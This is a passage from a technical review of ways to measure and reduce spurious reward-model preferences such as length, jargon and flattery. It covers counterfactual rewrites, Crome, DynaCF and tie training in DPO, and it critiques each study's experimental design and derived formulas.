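More generally, let $\tau$ be the property's true effect on the score, $a$ the effect of the rewriter's other changes when it adds the property, and $b$ their effect when it removes the property. A single rewrite measures $\tau + a$, and a double rewrite measures $\tau + a - b$. Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is right on average if the unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the score adds to the property's effect. If the tidier writing were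 worth only 0.6 in the second rewrite, the estimate in the example would be −0.1 instead of −0.5.

To test the method, they added more and more typos to reviews that began with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. When they applied the method to widely used reward models, length had a much smaller effect than in a plain comparison of long and short answers, so part of the apparent preference for length may come from other differences between those answers.

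A second rewrite can't remove changes that occur in only one direction. To make a description of a criminal justice degree negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", which made the description false. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The estimated effect of negative sentiment therefore includes the effect of the false statement.

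Bharadwaj and colleagues used this double-rewrite method for their test pairs, and their example of vagueness has a similar problem. The vague answer is a series of labeled points, such as "Data Utilization", and the specific answer is continuous prose. Some of the apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists. (The printed instruction for making answers less structured actually asks GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. This is presumably a copying error, since otherwise the two versions might not have differed in structure.)

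### Training with the padded answer rejected

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the property, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and left the chosen response unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each property and trained the four reward models on one property at a time. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples.

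The chosen and rejected responses in these pairs were separate answers to begin with, so they are not minimal contrast pairs. The rewrite adds one more difference, in the rejected response. A Bradley–Terry loss does little to correct a preference for a feature that both responses share, but if only the rejected response is padded, lowering the reward for padding reduces the loss.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

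| Property | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, the training probably overcorrected. Before training, the models preferred lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often, so lowering both rates moved the models away from human preferences. To learn when a list is useful, a model would need some pairs in which the response with the list is preferred, but the new pairs always penalize the property they target.

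Training on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, gave similar results. The models' skew for jargon fell to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%, but their skew for length was still 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

Correcting one preference can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature. Telling the two apart requires using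 the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring several features of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough evidence of this kind. Their experiment used a penalty instead of rewritten pairs, so it doesn't show that a bias shifted in Bharadwaj and colleagues' models, but skew and RewardBench scores can't rule it out.

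### Changing what should matter

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to know in advance which properties to penalize. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, which instead changes properties that should affect the score. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes of a good answer, such as accuracy and completeness, and lists what would raise or lower each one. It then rewrites a rejected response to improve a single attribute, or a chosen response to worsen one. Crome pairs each rewrite with its original, so its pairs are closer to minimal contrast pairs than Bharadwaj and colleagues' are. The rewrite is labeled as preferred when it improves the original and as rejected when it worsens it, so the rewriter's style alone doesn't reveal the label.

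The edits are still imprecise. In one example, Gemini makes an answer about global warming less accurate by changing gases that "trap heat" to gases that "make the sky brighter" and rewriting the closing note to say that there is only one major cause. To make the answer less clear, it deletes the explanation of trapped heat and an example about forests, which also makes the answer shorter and less complete.

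Crome adds neutral pairs to counter such side effects. It takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels the pair a tie. If the new question is how to boil an egg, neither Danube answer is any help, so differences in their length, style or even accuracy shouldn't affect the score. The loss for these pairs is meant to be lowest when both answers get the same score. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, and would push the scores apart.)

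The researchers check each edit with a second prompt, then keep only pairs that a reward model trained on the original data ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. This filter could undo some of the balance between the two kinds of edit. If that reward model already scores Gemini's style highly, it will rank many of the improved answers correctly, and the filter will drop those pairs. Pairs in which Gemini's version is worse would then be overrepresented.

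The researchers expanded a set of about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs to about 3.5 times its size. The table gives accuracy for models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The pairwise model compares two answers and picks the better one, while the scoring model rates each answer separately. RRM is an earlier method that adds responses from other questions.

| Reward model | Training data | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench | reWordBench |
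|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Original pairs | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Scoring | Original pairs | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Scoring | RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Scoring | Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Crome didn't help on held-out pairs from its own source, but it did help on the two outside benchmarks. The pairwise model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety items rose from 77.5% to 87.1%. On the hard chat items, the scoring model did worse with Crome (65.8%) than with RRM (69.2%).

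Crome leads RRM by eight points on reWordBench, Wu and colleagues' set of reworded and reformatted items. The pairwise model's accuracy was about 17% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench with Crome, and about 22% lower with RRM, so only about half of the lead comes from losing less accuracy when the wording changes. The other half comes from ranking the unaltered items better. The researchers had to reconstruct reWordBench because Wu and colleagues had not released it.

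Crome's reward models also chose better answers. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers by Gemma-2-9B-IT, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. On harmful prompts, 39.4% of attacks succeeded with Crome and 42.1% with the ordinary model. Crome's rate was lower, at 32.2%, when it picked from only two answers. Choosing from more candidates made the results less safe with every reward model tested, including Crome's.

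In the ablations, models trained only on improved and damaged answers did worse than those also trained on any kind of neutral pair (a tie). Neutral pairs with unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score. The best reWordBench score, about 12.5 points above RRM, came from pairs in which Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content but kept its original style.

### The attribute or the rewriter's wording

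A reward model trained on rewritten answers could learn to penalize flattery, or only the phrases that GPT-4o uses when told to flatter. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test rewrites from the same instructions, so learning either would have improved the test results. The model could also have learned to penalize GPT-4o's style in general, because GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected responses in the training pairs. The test pairs would not show this, because GPT-4o wrote both versions and a penalty for its style would cancel out.

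Having people or another model write the test pairs would help, as would training on rejected responses that GPT-4o has rewritten without adding the property.

Crome provides some evidence on other rewriters. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT in place of Gemini, the pairwise model scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. Both scores are above RRM's but well below those with Gemini, so the result depends partly on which model writes the edits. The reconstructed reWordBench also contains paraphrases by GPT-4o, which wrote none of Crome's training pairs. But because paraphrases are meant to leave accuracy and clarity unchanged, they test whether a model is unaffected by new wording, not whether it detects when an unfamiliar rewriter has damaged an answer. The paper also does not test whether a model trained without one attribute, such as accuracy, would still respond to it.

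He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used outside benchmarks and a control that Bharadwaj and colleagues lacked. They identified six habits that a reward model seemed to overvalue, including padding, polished language and needlessly firm advice. GPT-4o added these habits to rejected Skywork responses. The control used the same number of ordinary preference pairs. The table gives accuracy on two collections of biased responses:

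| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

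On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain. Some of the improvement in Bharadwaj and colleagues' models could also come from further training of any kind. The rewritten pairs added to the gain, especially on JudgeBiasBench. On RewardHackBench's style items, they did no better than ordinary pairs for any of the three models, but on items with broken reasoning, which is not one of the six habits, they did four to five points better for two models and equally well for the third. A model that had learned only GPT-4o's stock phrases would probably not show this pattern.

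Models may also have learned more from the rewrites than He and colleagues intended. For the habit of adding precise statements of uncertainty, their example is a forecast to which GPT-4o adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", although nothing in the question supports that number. A model trained to reject this answer could be learning to reject unsupported claims, which would be useful but is not about style.

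*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites responses but doesn't train on the rewrites. It uses simple rules to strip formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the chosen response, then measures how much the margin changes. If the margin changes a lot, the current model is probably relying on those features, so DynaCF gives the original pair less weight in the loss. For example, if the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the pair's weight is 0.6. The weight falls further if the model's preference reverses, but never below 0.1.

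On the hard items of RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to the better answer, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for Qwen3-8B. The model never trains on the edited responses, so it can't learn a rewriter's phrases from them. The timing of the measurement mattered. Qwen3-4B's overall score was 69.0% with ordinary training, 66.4% when the researchers fixed the weights before training, and 73.1% when they kept updating them. Which pairs encourage a shortcut evidently depends on what the model has already learned.

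## Pairs of equal value that differ in an irrelevant feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs always penalized the padded answer, so training could push the model too far against padding. In a tied pair, the two responses are equally good and differ only in another feature, such as length, so neither should win. Crome uses a special loss to train on its tied pairs, called neutral pairs. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, showed that the ordinary DPO loss also works if a coin toss decides which response counts as chosen. They call this tie training and worked out its effects in a model simple enough to solve.

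### A model with two features

In a log-linear policy, every response has a fixed list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and training changes only the weight $\theta$ on each one, with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$. Causal features determine how good a response is, and spurious features don't. Take one of each, correctness and length, and let $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one in each. The DPO margin is then

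$$w_c\,\Delta c + w_s\,\Delta s$$

where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are $\beta$ times the change in each weight since training began. For small margins, Moya and colleagues approximate the slope of the loss by a straight line and solve for the point where training settles. With two features, their solution is equivalent to

$$w_s = \frac{2\,\big(\mu_s - \mu_c\,\Sigma_{cs}/\Sigma_{cc}\big)}{\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2/\Sigma_{cc}}$$

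Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the averages of $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ over the training pairs, $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are the averages of their squares, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ is the average of their product.

Length can gain weight in two ways. First, if chosen responses are longer on average, $\mu_s$ is positive and increases $w_s$ from the first training step. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar argument about recommender systems. Second, a correlation between length and correctness can give length a weight even when $\mu_s$ is zero.

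For example, suppose both differences are always +1 or −1, and the chosen response is the more correct one in 60% of pairs:

| Chosen response is longer in | $\Sigma_{cs}$ | $w_c$ | $w_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% of pairs | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 60% of pairs | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 55% of pairs | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

With correlation alone, the model learns a negative weight on length, because more correct responses tend to be longer in that dataset but the chosen responses aren't.

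Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight changes unless the two routes cancel, which they treat as a rare coincidence. But the routes do cancel in the last row, where the annotator picks the more correct response 60% of the time regardless of length. They also cancel whenever annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model based only on the causal features, provided that the features aren't perfectly correlated and training runs to convergence on unlimited data. This follows from the model, though the paper doesn't include this conclusion.

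Lasting reliance on length must therefore have another cause. Annotators may prefer long answers. They may also pick the better response every time, however small its lead, which departs from the Bradley–Terry model and need not produce an exact cancellation. Or training may stop too early. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the annotator used only causal features, and the spurious weights rose and then slowly fell during 15,000 steps. They attribute the mismatch with their formula to margins that had grown too large for the approximation, but the cancellation would also produce an early rise and a slow decline.

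### More data from the same source

More training pairs improve the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ but don't change their true values. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and an error from the change in conditions, which doesn't. To a first approximation, the spurious weight changes the average log-likelihood of the correct preferences by half of $w_s$ times the change in $\mu_s$. If length still predicts quality as it did in training, the learned weight does no harm.

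They tested this with a small neural network that received a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features. In the test data, the spurious features favored the wrong answer. Without ties, accuracy stayed near 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy reached about 70% with the larger training sets, but ties made little visible difference with the small ones.

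The design strongly favored the shortcut. The labels depended on a hidden quality score, which the causal features measured with considerable noise. Judging by the published settings, one spurious feature tracked the score far more precisely. That feature was the best available predictor of the training labels, so more data of the same kind did not train the network to ignore it.

### What each kind of pair teaches

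The same equations can be used to compare what a minimal contrast pair and a tied pair each contribute. The comparison below is derived from the model, and Moya and colleagues do not report it. When two responses differ in correctness, the more correct one wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-unit lead in the Bradley–Terry model. Training starts at the reference model and continues until the loss stops falling.

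| Training pairs | $w_c$ | $w_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| The more correct response is also longer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimal pairs that differ only in correctness | 1 | 0 |
| Ties that differ only in length, labeled both ways | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs that differ in both, plus minimal pairs | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs that differ in both, plus ties | 1 | 0 |

If correctness and length always change together, the loss depends only on the sum of their weights, so each training step changes both equally. Training on a minimal pair changes only the correctness weight. When a dataset contains both kinds of pair, the minimal pairs show that correctness alone accounts for the 73%, so length explains none of it.

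However, the minimal pairs have to isolate the causal feature that the spurious feature changes with. In the paper's closest experiment, the spurious feature always changed together with one causal feature, and other pairs changed only a different causal feature. These pairs couldn't separate the two features that changed together, and the spurious weight stayed above zero however much data the model had. Adding ties brought the weight toward zero.

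A tie labeled both ways has the average loss $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)]$, where $m$ is its margin, and this loss is lowest at $m = 0$. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tie pulls the margin toward zero with a strength proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. The pull is zero at $m = 0$ and levels off when the margin is large.

Zero in the table means no change from the reference model. If the reference model already favors long answers, DPO on minimal pairs does not act on that preference, and DPO on ties keeps it from changing. A linear explicit reward model has no reference to subtract, so ties push its entire weight on length toward zero.

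In a mixed dataset, let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ the average squared length difference in the ties. The ties add $(1-\alpha)\sigma^2/\alpha$ to the denominator of the formula for $w_s$. If length and correctness are uncorrelated, $\Sigma_{ss} = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 5$, making 30% of the pairs ties reduces $w_s$ to about a third of its size without ties. Moya and colleagues' simulations with the same ratio of variances closely matched the predicted reductions. Their theorem for many features also assumes that adding ties doesn't strengthen the forces driving the spurious weights, but the two-feature formula shows a reduction without this assumption.

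### Choosing between hotels

In a test with a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's value depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on value but correlated with it almost perfectly in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs.

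In the ties, two hotels had nearly equal value. One got the best spurious details and the other the worst, at random, and the label was random too. As a control, the researchers also made ties in which the spurious details followed the small remaining difference in value. Ties made up 30% of the data, and the mixed set contained 10% high-contrast ties and 90% control ties. The table gives accuracy when the spurious details correlated with value as in training, when they didn't correlate at all, and when the correlation was reversed:

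| Training | As in training | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Control ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| Mixed ties | 90.8 | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| High-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 22.5 points without lowering it on the ordinary test. Control ties produced more than half of that gain. Some of the gain could come from training on about 2,100 additional examples, since no comparison model was given the same number of extra ordinary pairs. The ten-point gap between control and high-contrast ties is better evidence for the mechanism. Even a small share of ties had a large effect. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half.

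The two responses in each pair presumably just named different hotels, so the spurious features were in the prompt, not in the wording of the answer. The experiment shows that ties can change which facts a model uses to choose, but it doesn't test whether they can remove a token-level artifact.

### Mixed results across training methods

The log-linear model predicts that a stronger link between a spurious feature and the label will produce more reliance on it. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, varied the strength of the link directly. They built nine datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the pairs had a spurious pattern, such as a date that appeared only in the chosen answer. They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, by supervised training on the chosen answers, by DPO and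 by KTO, a method that learns from responses individually marked as good or bad. That made 162 trained models. The table shows average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%:

| Task and spurious pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
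| Questions on a text, dates | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a text, answers late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a text, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Accuracy often stayed the same with more spurious data, and sometimes it rose. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods do better at mathematics and supervised training does better at questions about a text. But supervised training also had the largest fall in accuracy, on the dataset where the chosen answer was always "no answer", and finished well below DPO there. Most scores on two of the three instruction-following tasks were close to zero, so those tasks provide little evidence.

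DPO may have been stable only because it barely changed the models. Supervised training made three passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003. At the 10% level, DPO's average scores on the four sets of questions about a text all fell between 30.5% and 31.1%, as one would expect if the models had changed little. The paper doesn't report scores from before training, which would help test this.

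Accuracy is also a poor measure of reliance on spurious details here. A model that has learned to put a date in every answer can still answer correctly, but one that has learned to reply "no answer" usually can't. Moya and colleagues' reversed tests detect reliance much more directly, because a model that follows the spurious details in them makes the wrong choice.

### From fixed features to words

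In the log-linear model, training on a tie that differs only in length affects the weight for correctness only through the correlation between length and correctness. A language model uses the same parameters for many purposes, as the changes in shared suffixes showed, so training on ties could also disturb what it has learned about correctness. The hotel model's accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change, which suggests that this side effect was small, at least for that task.

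The formula's numbers are less likely to carry over. The approximate loss is lowest when the margin on every pair is 2, which is far outside the range where the approximation is good. The formula is therefore accurate only when the features predict the labels weakly, as in the 60% example, and not when a model gets 92% of its choices right. Simulations by Moya and colleagues confirm that the formula underestimates spurious weights when margins are large.

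A more basic difficulty is that the model treats correctness as one of its features. In Razin and colleagues' analysis with fixed representations, an implicit reward model trained to prefer "yes" over "no" learned nothing about "certainly" and "nope". For such a model, the Danube pair differs in two features, correctness and the choice between "Black" and "Red", although a reader would call the pair minimal.

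Ties between paraphrases might help with this. Suppose the training data contains "yes" over "no" and also a tie between "yes" and "certainly", labeled both ways. The tie is satisfied only when both words have the same implicit reward, so as the reward for "yes" rises relative to "no", the reward for "certainly" has to rise too. In the fixed-representation analysis, the model would then rank "certainly" above "nope", which the "yes" over "no" pair alone would not teach it to do. Only words that occur in the ties would benefit. This too is a derivation, and neither paper on tie training tests it.

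### What ties cost

If developers know which feature is spurious, they can make ties by editing it. *Selective Tie Learning* gives an example with real text from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. The safe answer was always preferred, and the researchers inserted emojis so that it usually had more of them than the unsafe answer in training and fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer without its emojis, so the two were nearly identical and equally good.

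The paper's main concern is how to get by with fewer ties. Since a tie has no effect when the model is already indifferent, the researchers first trained a model without ties and then picked the ties to which it gave the largest margins, in either direction. With 500 ties, accuracy on reversed tests was:

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
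| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Selection also matters because some ties increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Suppose a model gives too much weight to both length and flattery, and a tie pairs a long, plain answer with a shorter, slightly more flattering one. If the model scores the long answer higher, training closes the gap partly by lowering the weight on length and partly by raising the weight on flattery. When ordinary responses differ much more in flattery than in length, the model's total reliance on spurious features goes up. In simulations with a log-linear model, the formula in *Selective Tie Learning* correctly predicted 99.8% of the time whether a single tie would raise or lower this reliance.

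Both papers leave open how to reliably build a pool of candidate ties when the spurious features are unknown. Moya and colleagues suggest rewriting answers in ways that preserve their content, or pairing answers taken from other prompts. Someone still has to check that the two responses are equally good, but small random errors do little damage. In a simulation where tied responses differed slightly in the causal features, ties still reduced the spurious weights about as much as predicted.

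Consistent errors are more serious. Suppose a judge who likes long answers declares a tie whenever the longer answer is one unit longer and 0.2 units less correct. The loss on these pairs is lowest when $w_s = 0.2\,w_c$, so ties meant to remove the preference for length would instead train the model to treat extra length as making up for mistakes.
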